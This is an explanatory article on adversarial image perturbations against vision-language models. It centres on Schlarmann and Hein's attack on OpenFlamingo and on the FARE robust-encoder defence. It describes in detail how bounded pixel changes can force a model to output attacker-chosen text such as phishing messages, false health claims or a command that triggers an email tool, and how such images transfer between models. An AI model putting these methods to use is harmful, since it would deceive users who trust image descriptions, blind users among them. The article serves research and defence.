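# Schlarmann and Hein on imperceptible image attacks against multimodal foundation models

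## Adversarial images and vision-language models before August 2023

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, ask questions about them and, if they cannot see well, learn what is in front of them. Like older image-recognition networks, the models can give a wrong answer when someone computes the right tiny change to a picture, even though a person comparing the two pictures sees no difference. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the changed picture is called an adversarial example.

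In August 2023, Christian Schlarmann and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen tested adversarial images on OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model. They reported in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (their term for vision-language models) that changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range could make OpenFlamingo output a caption they had chosen. They were concerned about honest users who receive altered images from someone else. Their work built on ten years of research on image classifiers, and several papers from the preceding months had already reported similar results.

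### Why many tiny changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it assign a label they had chosen. AlexNet labelled several unrelated pictures "ostrich" after such changes. Random noise was far less effective. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right after the team added noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. Perturbations about a sixteenth as large, computed for a particular classifier, reduced that classifier's accuracy to zero.

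Digital images usually store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. CLIP, the network OpenFlamingo uses to process images, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values in all. Attackers in this literature work under a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change they may make to any single value, as a fraction of the full range. At ε = 1/255, they may change a value of 120 to 119 or 121.

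Suppose the network were only a linear score: multiply each of the 150,528 values by a weight and add up the products. An attacker who knows the weights raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative one. Each of these changes pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₅₀,₅₂₈|).

If the weights have an average size of m, this comes to 150,528/255 × m, or about 590m. Changing 590 values of average weight from zero to full brightness would have the same effect. Random steps of +1 and −1 mostly cancel out. If the weights are all the same size, such steps typically shift the score by about 1.5m, nearly 400 times less.

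Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The cap on the change to each value stays fixed while the combined effect on the output grows with the number of values, so even a simple linear model has adversarial examples if its input has enough values. A real network has no single list of weights, but near a given picture its gradient can serve as one. The gradient gives, for every pixel value, the rate at which the output would change if that value moved slightly. Goodfellow and his co-authors used only the sign of each gradient entry, and changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph with a perturbation the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

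It is doubtful that the linear explanation fits real networks well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its main assumption, that a network behaves linearly close to a given input, and found it false. The networks were markedly non-linear even within a small perturbation of the input, and more so in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The sum above therefore shows that tiny changes can add up, but leaves open why trained networks are so vulnerable to them.

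Later evidence better supports the role of input size. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on three image datasets, each at four resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. Adversarial examples became easier to construct as the resolution rose. For a vegetable seed classifier built on CLIP, the mean squared change per value needed to fool it on 90% of images fell about tenfold from the lowest resolution to the highest. The team could not determine whether the cause was the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the networks.

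### What the attacker wants and has

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and what the attacker may alter. The budget ε limits the size of the alterations.

An untargeted attack only tries to make the output wrong, while a targeted attack tries to produce an output the attacker has chosen. In experiments on classifiers by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, forcing a chosen label took only a little more distortion than forcing any wrong label, and the gap was smaller for larger images. Captions, unlike labels, don't come from a fixed list, and a targeted attack on them can be judged by two standards. Exact-string success requires the attacker's text to appear word for word in the output. Semantic success requires only that the output describe the content the attacker wanted, in any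 wording.

An attacker's knowledge of a model depends mostly on access to its weights. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can use them to compute gradients through the model. Anyone can do this if the developers publish the model. Without the weights, an attacker can compute the image on another model and use it against the intended one. This is called a transfer attack, and it works because different networks tend to share weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues tested digit images computed against one network on five others and found error rates between 2% and 87%, depending on the pair. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) applied such attacks to commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

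Adversarial examples transfer between models much less reliably when the attacker wants a particular answer. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a large 2017 study in which transferable untargeted examples were easy to find, but targeted examples rarely made the second model give the attacker's chosen label.

### OpenFlamingo

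DeepMind described its vision-language model Flamingo in 2022 but kept the weights private. In *OpenFlamingo*, Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023) built an open replication in sizes from 3 to 9 billion parameters. The 9-billion version averaged 89% of the performance of the same-sized Flamingo model. OpenFlamingo joins two networks that other groups had already trained, and the weights of both stayed fixed during training.

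OpenFlamingo combines a vision encoder with a language model. The encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, divides an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns it into vectors the language model can process. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs to place images and matching descriptions close together in a shared vector space, as Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust CLIP*. The language model is MPT-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters.

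The OpenFlamingo team mainly trained the connection between CLIP and MPT-7B. A small network called a resampler, a design from *Flamingo* (2022), condenses CLIP's patch vectors into a fixed number of visual tokens, whatever the size of the input. Cross-attention modules at every fourth layer of MPT-7B then combine image and text information, with each text position supplying a query and the visual tokens supplying the keys and values. The overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how, in Flamingo's design, a learned gate on each module sets how strongly the image affects the text. No component checks whether CLIP's vectors match what a person would see, so if a perturbation changes the vectors, the language model works from the changed ones.

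OpenFlamingo writes a caption one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image and the text so far, adds a token and repeats. The probability of a whole caption y for an image x is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_L | y₁ … y_(L−1), x).

Every factor depends on the pixels, so an attacker with the model's weights can compute how each pixel value affects the probability of any sentence, including ones unrelated to the picture. Long targets should be harder than short ones because the token probabilities multiply. If an attack gets each token to a probability of 0.9, a three-token target has a probability of 0.73 and a ten-token target has a probability of 0.35.

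The model's behaviour also depends on the examples in its prompt. In four-shot prompting, the user supplies four images with their captions, then the image to be captioned and a cue such as "Output:", and the model continues the pattern. Zero-shot prompting leaves out the example images, though Gao and colleagues, following Flamingo's developers, keep two sample captions as text. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people, the 9-billion-parameter model's CIDEr score was 79.5 with zero-shot prompting and 89.0 with four-shot. CIDEr measures how closely generated captions match human ones, and scores can exceed 100. Four-shot prompting also gives an attacker five images to alter instead of one.

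Researchers value OpenFlamingo, which was never a widely used product, because its weights are public and it uses the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA, another open vision-language model. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) still tests both models, measuring how well attacks transfer from one to the other.

### Steering captions, 2017 to July 2023

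Attacks on captioning systems are older than models like OpenFlamingo. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017, published at ACL 2018), Chen, Zhang and colleagues attacked Show-and-Tell, which passes the output of an image-recognition network to a small recurrent language network. With white-box access, they got the exact caption they wanted for 95.8% of 1,000 COCO photographs. The system captioned an altered photograph of a stop sign "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed", and the altered images looked identical to the originals. They believed they were the first to attack a captioning system, but a few months earlier *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017) had obtained chosen captions from a system that labels regions of a picture.

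Chen and colleagues achieved that success rate with targets taken only from captions that Show-and-Tell had generated for other photographs, because the system could only produce the sort of caption it had learned from its training data. An attacker could swap one harmless description for another, which might mislead somebody who relies on captions, but could not expect the system to produce a web address or an instruction to the reader. A general language model like MPT-7B is not limited to captions.

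Chen and colleagues also tried fooling the image-recognition network alone. Two standard attacks made it output the wrong label every time, but the caption contained that label or a related word in only 22.4% of cases for one attack and 34.5% for the other. To control the caption, they had to compute the perturbation through the language network as well. Few people followed this up at first. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) still found attacks on captioning less popular than attacks on other vision tasks.

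Interest picked up in 2023, when several open models appeared that joined a vision encoder to a large language model. In May, Zhao and colleagues tested attacks that didn't require access to the victim model's weights. They computed adversarial images using public encoders such as CLIP, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and gave them to LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and other models. They judged the outputs by how well they matched the meaning of the target text. For the target "a hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911", BLIP-2 returned "a pencil drawing of sports car is shown".

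The attack's success depended heavily on the victim model. On a scale of similarity in meaning between the answer and the target, transfer alone raised MiniGPT-4's score from 0.42 to 0.52, but LLaVA's only from 0.39 to 0.40. When the attacker could also query the victim repeatedly and adjust the image, the scores rose to 0.61 and 0.54 respectively. So by the spring of 2023 there was decent evidence that a barely visible change could pull some models towards a chosen subject. The study did not measure whether an attacker could make a model repeat a chosen sentence, which is a stricter test.

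*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) and separate work by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues studied malicious users who give a model altered images to obtain harmful text from it. The perturbations were large or had no limit, since these users have nobody to hide them from. A third-party attacker, who is neither the user nor the developer, manipulates an image that an honest user later gives to the model. That user must not notice the change, so the size of the perturbation limit ε becomes decisive.

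In July 2023, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues published *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, which considered attacks by a third party on a chatbot's user. In their scenario, the victim finds an interesting picture on a web page, or receives one by email, and asks a chatbot about it. With white-box access to LLaVA and to PandaGPT, a model that also accepts sound, the researchers made the model answer with text chosen by the attacker, such as a phishing message. They also made the model's first answer contain an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, which the model kept following because its earlier answers remained part of the conversation.

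These attacks were proofs of concept, shown in a handful of examples without success rates. An attentive user could also have noticed the planted instruction, which appeared in the model's first answer, or the perturbation, which the researchers had not bounded and which looked like a processing fault in some of the pictures. The researchers called making such perturbations imperceptible "an interesting topic for future work". It remained open whether a third party could dictate a model's answer to an honest user, word for word, by changing the picture in a way the user would not notice.

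## The 2023 attack on OpenFlamingo and what it means for users

Schlarmann and Hein tested imperceptible image attacks on OpenFlamingo in a paper for a workshop of the 2023 International Conference on Computer Vision. They assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and may change each pixel value by at most 1/255 or, in a second set of tests, 4/255. They measured how much these changes could degrade the model's captions and answers, and how often they could make it write a sentence the attacker had chosen in advance.

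### The two objectives

Both attacks start from the probability that OpenFlamingo gives to a caption. That probability is a product of many factors below 1 and soon becomes too small to compute with reliably, so researchers work with its negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

−log p(y | x) = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | y₁, x) − … − log p(y_L | y₁ … y_(L−1), x).

This sum, the negative log-likelihood, is near zero for a caption the model is almost certain to write and large for an unlikely one. In the untargeted attack, y is a correct caption for the photograph, and the attacker looks for the altered image that makes the sum as large as possible, regardless of what the model writes instead.

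In the targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with a chosen sentence ŷ and makes the sum as small as possible. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, later wrote this objective out in full. With the sign changed to match the formula above, it is

minimise −[log p(ŷ₁ | t, x̃) + log p(ŷ₂ | t, ŷ₁, x̃) + … + log p(ŷ_m | t, ŷ₁ … ŷ_(m−1), x̃)]

subject to |x̃ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

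where x is the original image, x̃ the altered one, t the text of the prompt and m the number of tokens in the target.

The attacker calculates each target token's probability given the earlier target tokens, regardless of what the model would have written. To score the fifth token, the attacker feeds in the first four as if the model had already produced them. This gives a useful gradient for every token from the first iteration, when the model is still captioning the photograph correctly. When the attack works, the model writes those four tokens itself and then predicts the fifth from the same context the attacker used. If the first token comes out wrong, most of the optimization for later tokens is wasted because it assumed a different context.

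### How Auto-PGD finds the image

Schlarmann and Hein searched for the altered image with Auto-PGD, or APGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, had designed it to test defences for image classifiers. The older method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats gradient steps of a fixed length, and its success depends heavily on that length. If the steps are too long, pixel values jump back and forth between the two ends of the budget. APGD adjusts the length as it goes:

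1. Compute the gradient of the objective for every pixel value and move each value one step in the direction that improves the objective.
2. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or has left the valid range.
3. Combine three quarters of this step with a quarter of the previous movement, which smooths the search, and enforce the budget again.
4. Store the new image if it is the best so far.
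5. At checkpoints fixed in advance, review progress. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps improved the objective, or the best result has stalled at the current step length, halve the length and restart from the best image.

APGD takes long steps early to explore the allowed changes, then shorter ones to refine the best candidate. Its checkpoints are fractions of the total number of iterations, so a run of 5,000 iterations explores for longer than a run of 500. Croce and Hein compared APGD with the best of six versions of PGD on 43 classifiers, using the standard loss. APGD was the stronger attack on 32 of the classifiers.

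### Dictating a caption

Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo on COCO photographs, using zero-shot prompting and 500 iterations per image. They made it output "Please reset your password" in 51.66% of cases when each pixel value could change by at most 1/255, or one brightness level, and in every case at 4/255. A longer false statement about vaccination was much harder to obtain, with success rates of 4% at 1/255 and 83.8% at 4/255. A third party who has the weights can therefore make a model output a chosen sentence by changing each pixel value by at most one brightness level, though success at that limit depends heavily on the sentence.

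Length explains part of the gap, because the token probabilities multiply. At 0.9 per token, a four-token target has a probability of 0.66. To give a ten-token target the same chance, the attacker would have to raise each token to about 0.96 with the same pixels and the same perturbation budget. If the model always picks the most likely token instead of sampling, the product matters less, but the attacker must still make each extra token the model's top choice.

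The wording of the target sentence probably also matters. A language model is likely to continue "Please reset your" with "password" even without an image, but few captions lead naturally to a claim about vaccines. In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues ran 500 iterations against LLaVA at 2/255. An insult followed by a refusal to answer more questions worked on all 25 images, while a slightly shorter sentence about side effects after vaccination worked on 13.

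The success rates also understate what a patient attacker could do. In a separate test on 100 images, Schlarmann and Hein raised the number of iterations from 100 to 5,000, and the success rate rose from 12% to 83%. In 2024, using 10,000 iterations against LLaVA raised the average success rate for six sentences at 2/255 from 59.3% to 100%. Even with the 4% success rate for the vaccination sentence, an attacker with the weights can check every altered picture before posting it and discard the failures. An attacker who doesn't mind which photograph carries the message would need about 25 attempts on average.

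With four-shot prompting, Schlarmann and Hein altered either all five images or only the query image, the one the model has to caption. Altering only the query image is closer to their concern about honest users, because a stranger who posts a picture online rarely controls the examples in someone else's prompt.

### Spoiling captions and answers

Schlarmann and Hein measured the untargeted attack on captions with CIDEr, a score that Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed to reward captions that resemble what most people write about a picture. The method reduces words to their stems and lists every sequence of one to four words in the caption and in the human captions of the same picture. Each sequence's weight grows with its frequency in the sentence and shrinks with the number of other pictures whose captions contain it. In a collection of 1,000 pictures, a phrase found in the captions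 of 500 has a rarity factor of log(1000/500), about 0.7, while one found in the captions of only two has a factor of 6.2. Naming the unusual thing in the picture therefore counts about nine times as much as a stock phrase.

The weights for sequences of length n form a vector g. The score for that length is the average cosine similarity between the generated caption c and the m human captions s₁ to s_m:

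CIDErₙ = (1/m) × [cos(g(c), g(s₁)) + … + cos(g(c), g(s_m))].

CIDEr is the mean of these scores for n = 1 to 4. The version commonly used on COCO multiplies the result by a constant, so published scores can exceed 100.

OpenFlamingo scored 84.01 on unaltered COCO photographs. Under attack, it scored 9.59 at 1/255 and 1.69 at 4/255. For comparison, captions that Schlarmann and Hein shuffled at random among the photographs scored about 3. A shuffled caption still accurately describes some photograph and shares a few ordinary phrases with the correct caption. In the paper's printed examples, which were not selected for effect, the model's captions under attack did not accurately describe any picture. Including captioned examples in the prompt protected the model only slightly.

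Much of the damage remained when Schlarmann and Hein undid the smallest pixel changes and kept the largest 60%. CIDEr was then 24.99 at 1/255 and 3.65 at 4/255. For the password sentence, 60% of the changes were still enough for a strong targeted attack at 4/255, but at 1/255 the attack needed more. This test doesn't show whether the attack survives ordinary image processing, because compression and resizing disturb the large changes too.

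The untargeted attack also left OpenFlamingo with low accuracy on two sets of questions about images, OK-VQA and VizWiz, and here example images in the prompt hardly helped. OK-VQA questions require outside knowledge. For VizWiz, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, collected more than 31,000 questions from blind people who took photographs with a phone and asked about them aloud. Many of the photographs are of poor quality, and many of the questions have no answer.

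Schlarmann and colleagues later repeated the 2023 attack on 200 questions from a third set, VQAv2. OpenFlamingo normally answers 48.5% of VQAv2 questions correctly, but its accuracy under attack was 6.9% at 2/255 and 6.5% at 4/255. The reruns took about five hours per 200 images, or a minute and a half per image, which is little time to spend on a picture that thousands of people might see. A stronger attack introduced in the same paper took about an eighth of the time.

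### The people at risk

In Schlarmann and Hein's main scenario, a malicious content provider publishes an ordinary-looking picture. A user gives it to a model, which returns a link to a malicious website, a false health claim or invented, alarming political news. They also considered blind people who rely on descriptions of their surroundings, and news organisations that generate articles from images, where one false caption could reach many readers. They argued that every deployed model of this kind needs countermeasures because people often trust model outputs without question.

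The paper's evidence supports some of these cases better than others. The phishing case depends on whether the user believes the message. Someone who asks for a description of a street scene and reads "Please reset your password" may well take it for a glitch, or may think the request comes from the app. A false caption that suits the picture, such as one about vaccine injuries under a photograph of a hospital bed, would deceive people more easily. But the vaccination sentence worked only 4% of the time at 1/255. Reaching 83.8% required changes of 4/255, and Schlarmann and colleagues later wrote that a user paying close attention could notice changes of that size. They considered changes of 2/255 completely imperceptible.

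Neither judgement comes from a study with human observers, and the 2023 paper did not include one. People would almost certainly miss a change of one brightness level (1/255), particularly since a user who finds a picture online has no original to compare it with. It is less certain that they would miss a change of 4/255.

The example of blind people and their surroundings is weaker than it first appears. Someone who photographs a medicine bottle creates the image on the spot, so a third party could alter its pixels only by tampering with the phone or the app. The same holds for the photographs in VizWiz, although OpenFlamingo's poor scores on them show that the attack also works on blurred and badly framed pictures.

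Blind people also ask models about pictures that other people post. The attacker's task is easier here than in the paper, because a user who can't see the picture can't see a heavy perturbation either. Keeping the perturbation small only helps to get the image past sighted people who see it first.

Others have since studied whether such users would believe a false description. In *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation*, Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave blind and low-vision people an app that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 60 diary entries from six of them, the average trust rating was 3.75 out of 5, and some participants relied on the app for advice about medication doses. The same researchers had earlier found that users were often sceptical of older, less accurate tools.

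*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, by Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), reviews earlier research in which blind users trusted automatic captions on social media too much and caught only about half the errors of an object-recognition tool. By contrast, people interviewed in *More Than Just Access* (2026) could seldom check a description, so they treated it with caution. One participant caught a wrong measurement only because they already knew the subject.

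"Trusted implicitly" overstates what these studies found, but caution is of limited use to someone who cannot check. The studies all concern a model's ordinary mistakes. A deliberate falsehood could be harder to catch, because the attacker can choose one that sounds plausible. Comparing the answers of several models might help. When Chen and colleagues showed 15 blind and low-vision participants how such answers differed, the participants identified unreliable claims 4.9 times as often as with a single description. A comparison like this could reveal an attack computed for one model if the other models described the image correctly. Asking the same model again would probably just produce the attacker's sentence again.

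Automated news writing is the least tested of the cases. Schlarmann and Hein measured captions and short answers. A newsroom's system would normally give the model other text along with the picture, and an editor might read the result, so it is unknown how much of an attacker's chosen caption would appear in the finished article.

### From one open model to every deployed one

The attacker in the experiments also knew the prompt. This assumption is reasonable for a captioning tool that sends the same instruction with every picture, but chat users can ask anything. In 2026 Schlarmann and Hein called it unrealistic to rely on a user giving one specific prompt right after uploading the image. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) found that an attack of the 2023 type on the newer model Qwen3-VL became much weaker when the question changed.

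The altered picture must also reach the model more or less intact. Social networks commonly shrink and recompress uploaded images, and lossy compression can easily shift a pixel value by more than one level, the maximum change allowed under the smaller budget. The 2023 paper reports no test of compression or rescaling. An attacker might be able to allow for such processing when computing the image, though this might require a larger perturbation. Without a test, it is unclear how much the processing would reduce the practical danger.

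Of the paper's claims, the call for countermeasures in every deployed model goes furthest beyond the data. Schlarmann and Hein attacked a single model, whose weights anyone could download, and did not test the resulting images on any other. Their warning applies almost directly to companies that build products on open models, since an attacker can obtain the same weights. Companies that kept their weights private also had reason for concern in 2023, because adversarial images had been transferring between classifiers for ten years, though these companies could fairly have said that nobody had yet used this method to make their models produce a chosen sentence. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, have since used images computed on public CLIP models to mislead commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their attacks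 changed what the models recognised in a picture, which is easier to transfer than an exact sentence.

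## Making the vision encoder resistant

OpenFlamingo and LLaVA receive images only as vectors from CLIP. If CLIP produced nearly the same vectors for an altered photograph as for the original, the language model would be unlikely to answer differently. In *Robust CLIP* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2024), Schlarmann and colleagues retrained CLIP to do this and left the rest of each model unchanged. They called their method FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) and published the new encoders.

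### How FARE retrains CLIP

Let φ₀ be the original encoder and φ the encoder in training. For each training image x, FARE minimises

L(x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²,

where the maximum runs over all images z with |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Each round of training first runs a ten-step gradient attack to find an altered image z whose vector is as far as possible from the one that original CLIP gives the clean image. It then updates φ's weights to bring the two vectors closer together. The team made two passes over the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, without using the labels, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. They trained one encoder with a budget of 2/255 and another with 4/255.

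The clean image is one of the candidates for z, so the loss can only be small if φ(x) also stays near φ₀(x). This is why the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the language model, which was trained on φ₀'s vectors and still receives similar ones. If the loss is at most δ, an attacker also cannot move the image's vector by more than 2√δ with any permitted change.

In practice the loss doesn't reach zero. On 500 ImageNet photographs attacked at 4/255, the mean squared distance from the original CLIP's vector for the clean image was 903.8 with ordinary CLIP and 81.9 with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. On clean photographs, FARE's distance was 47.6. CLIP produces a summary vector for the whole image and one vector for each patch. The team applied the loss only to the summary vector, although OpenFlamingo and LLaVA also use the patch vectors. Including the patch vectors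 in training used more memory and brought no improvement. The case for swapping encoders therefore rests more on test results than on the formula.

An earlier method, TeCoA, by Chengzhi Mao and colleagues, is supervised. It trains CLIP to assign attacked ImageNet photographs to the right class, by comparing the image's vector with text vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a dog". With t_k as the phrase for class k, ψ as CLIP's text encoder and y as the correct class, it minimises, for the worst permitted z,

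−log [exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_k)))].

Schlarmann and colleagues identified two problems with using this encoder in a vision-language model. Training uses only ImageNet's classes, so it can distort how CLIP represents everything else. Training also relies on cosine similarity, which depends only on a vector's direction, so it can change the vector's length arbitrarily. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use both direction and length. For TeCoA trained at 4/255, the mean squared distance from the original vector was 292.7 even on clean photographs, six times FARE's.

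### Dictated sentences and spoiled captions

The targeted test used the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The attacker had white-box access to the whole model, including the new encoder, and ran APGD for 10,000 iterations on each image. The six target texts included an insult, advice to sell stocks, a link to a website and a command that would make a model with an email tool send a message. Each text was tested on 25 images, and an attack counted as a success only if the model produced the exact target text.

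The attack succeeded every time with ordinary CLIP at both 2/255 and 4/255, but never with either encoder trained at 4/255. The table lists the 4/255 results alongside CIDEr scores on COCO, where the attacks were untargeted.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | CIDEr, clean | CIDEr, attacked at 2/255 | CIDEr, attacked at 4/255 | Target text produced at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 150 of 150 |
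| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 5 of 150 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 3 of 150 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 0 of 150 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 0 of 150 |

The undefended model resists none of the attacks at 2/255, but their success rate was only 59.3% at 500 iterations. A developer who had stopped there would have concluded that the model resists about four attacks in ten.

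FARE lowers performance even on images that haven't been attacked. With the encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA's CIDEr score on these clean images fell by 11%. Its accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, fell from 37.1% to 27.6%. Its F1 score on POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in a picture, fell from 84.5 to 76.3. The encoder trained at 2/255 lowers clean performance less but also gives less protection against attacks.

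Untargeted attacks also still do a lot of damage. At 4/255, FARE scores 40.9, which is far better than 3.1 but 60% below its clean score. At 2/255, the score fell by 44%. An attacker who only wants a blind user to get a wrong description would still often succeed.

### Why the 2023 attack looked strong enough

These scores come from a stronger attack than the one Schlarmann and Hein used in 2023. A COCO photograph has five human-written captions, and a model pushed away from one may still write something close to another. The new attack tries each caption in turn and keeps the worst result. It starts with fast, low-precision arithmetic, drops every image whose score has already collapsed, and uses slower, more precise arithmetic on the rest.

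On 200 COCO photographs, OpenFlamingo with FARE had a CIDEr score of 55.6 under the 2023 attack at 4/255. Under the new attack, which took only 40 minutes on average, it scored 21.7. Testing with the older attack would therefore have made FARE look more than twice as good as it was. With ordinary CLIP, the scores under the older and newer attacks were 2.9 and 1.1, a difference of no practical importance. Almost any competent attack breaks an undefended model, so the older attack's weakness showed only when it was tested on a defended one.

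### Images that work on both models

OpenFlamingo and LLaVA both use CLIP as their vision encoder, but they have different language models and different networks connecting those models to CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues gave each model the adversarial COCO images they had computed against the other at 4/255. These images reduced LLaVA's CIDEr score to 25.5 and OpenFlamingo's to 8.3. Attacks computed directly on each model reduced the scores further, to 3.1 and 1.1 respectively, but the transferred images were still very effective, likely because of the shared encoder. A company that kept its language model private could therefore still be exposed if it used a public encoder.

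When the receiving model used FARE trained at 4/255, the same images had almost no effect. LLaVA scored 108.8 and OpenFlamingo 75.7, about as high as on clean photographs. But the attacker had computed the images on ordinary CLIP. FARE's weights are public too, and if many products adopted it, attackers would compute their images on FARE instead. The transfer test was also untargeted, so it doesn't show that an image made to produce a chosen sentence in one model can produce it in the other.

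### Are stealthy attacks "no longer possible"?

The paper's abstract states that stealthy attacks by third parties on users "are no longer possible" once FARE replaces ordinary CLIP. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that FARE makes it much harder to plant a specific text, such as a phishing link, word for word. Even though the attacker had full access to the defended model, texts that had appeared every time with ordinary CLIP never appeared with the encoder trained at 4/255.

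Zero successes in 150 attempts is too little evidence to say that targeted attacks are "no longer possible". That result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and even 1% would be enough for an attacker willing to keep trying. Someone may also find a better targeted attack. The one tested broke ordinary CLIP every time, but the 2023 untargeted attack did so almost every time and still turned out to be weak against FARE.

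The test also counted an attack as successful only if the model produced the exact target string. In one example, the photograph showed a man skiing and the target string advised selling stocks because markets were crashing. LLaVA with FARE didn't produce that advice, but it described a man standing in front of a computer screen, which is wrong and perhaps closer to the attacker's subject than to the photograph. One example proves little, but the paper doesn't measure how often attacks moved the output toward the target's meaning without producing the exact string.

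Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, repeated the targeted test with three target captions, 25 COCO images and a version of FARE retrained for larger images. They described its resistance as partial at a budget of 4/255 and found that attacks largely succeeded again at 8/255. The larger budget is twice the one FARE was trained to resist, and a sighted user might notice the change to the image, so this result doesn't contradict the claim about imperceptible attacks.

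### Defences since FARE

Malik and colleagues argue that FARE's central idea, keeping the encoder close to the original CLIP, limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead took encoders that other researchers had trained on attacked images from the start, using web-scale image-text data, and then trained LLaVA to work with them. This gives up FARE's main convenience, since the language model has to be retrained.

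Under a strong untargeted attack at 8/255, LLaVA scored 53.1 on COCO with one of these encoders, compared with 17.9 with FARE and 1.6 with ordinary CLIP. On clean images, it scored 120.3 with the new encoder, close to the 121.3 with ordinary CLIP and well above the 108.7 with FARE. The new encoder also suppressed the targeted attacks. A robust model can therefore describe clean images almost as well as an ordinary one, if there is enough money to train it.

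It is less clear that closeness to CLIP held FARE back. The better encoder was free of that constraint, but it had also trained on far more attacked data. Malik and colleagues tested another encoder without the constraint, trained only on attacked ImageNet pictures, and it did worse than FARE, with an average captioning score of 7.3 against 13.0 under the strong attack. That encoder was also smaller, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint either. Still, the scale and kind of training data explain the results at least as well as freedom from CLIP does.

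They also tried training the rest of LLaVA on attacked images. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, this lowered the average captioning score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8 and added no robustness. With the robust encoder, it slightly raised the average captioning score under attack, from 41.6 to 43.5. These results support the 2024 decision to start with the encoder.

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* stays much closer to FARE, keeping its loss and adding a second term that pulls the attacked image's vector towards the text vector of its own caption and away from that of the most similar wrong caption. With both methods trained on COCO, the average captioning score at 4/255 was 32.7, against 30.6 for FARE, while the clean score was 80.8, against 82.7. Most of the robustness comes from FARE's loss. At 2/255, it scored 39.2 alone, the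 caption term scored 30.1 alone, and the two together scored 41.5. The captioning attacks were untargeted, so these results don't show whether the added term makes it harder to force the model to output a sentence the attacker chose.

Another approach takes less computation. It leaves the model unchanged and processes each picture before the model receives it. In *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) found that moving an attacked picture sideways by three pixels could restore LLaVA's correct answer, while moving it by fourteen did not. Fourteen pixels is the width of one of CLIP's patches, so the longer move leaves each patch's contents intact. The perturbation apparently depends on where its pixels fall within a patch. Their defence smooths the picture slightly, then shifts, rotates or rescales it by a random amount.

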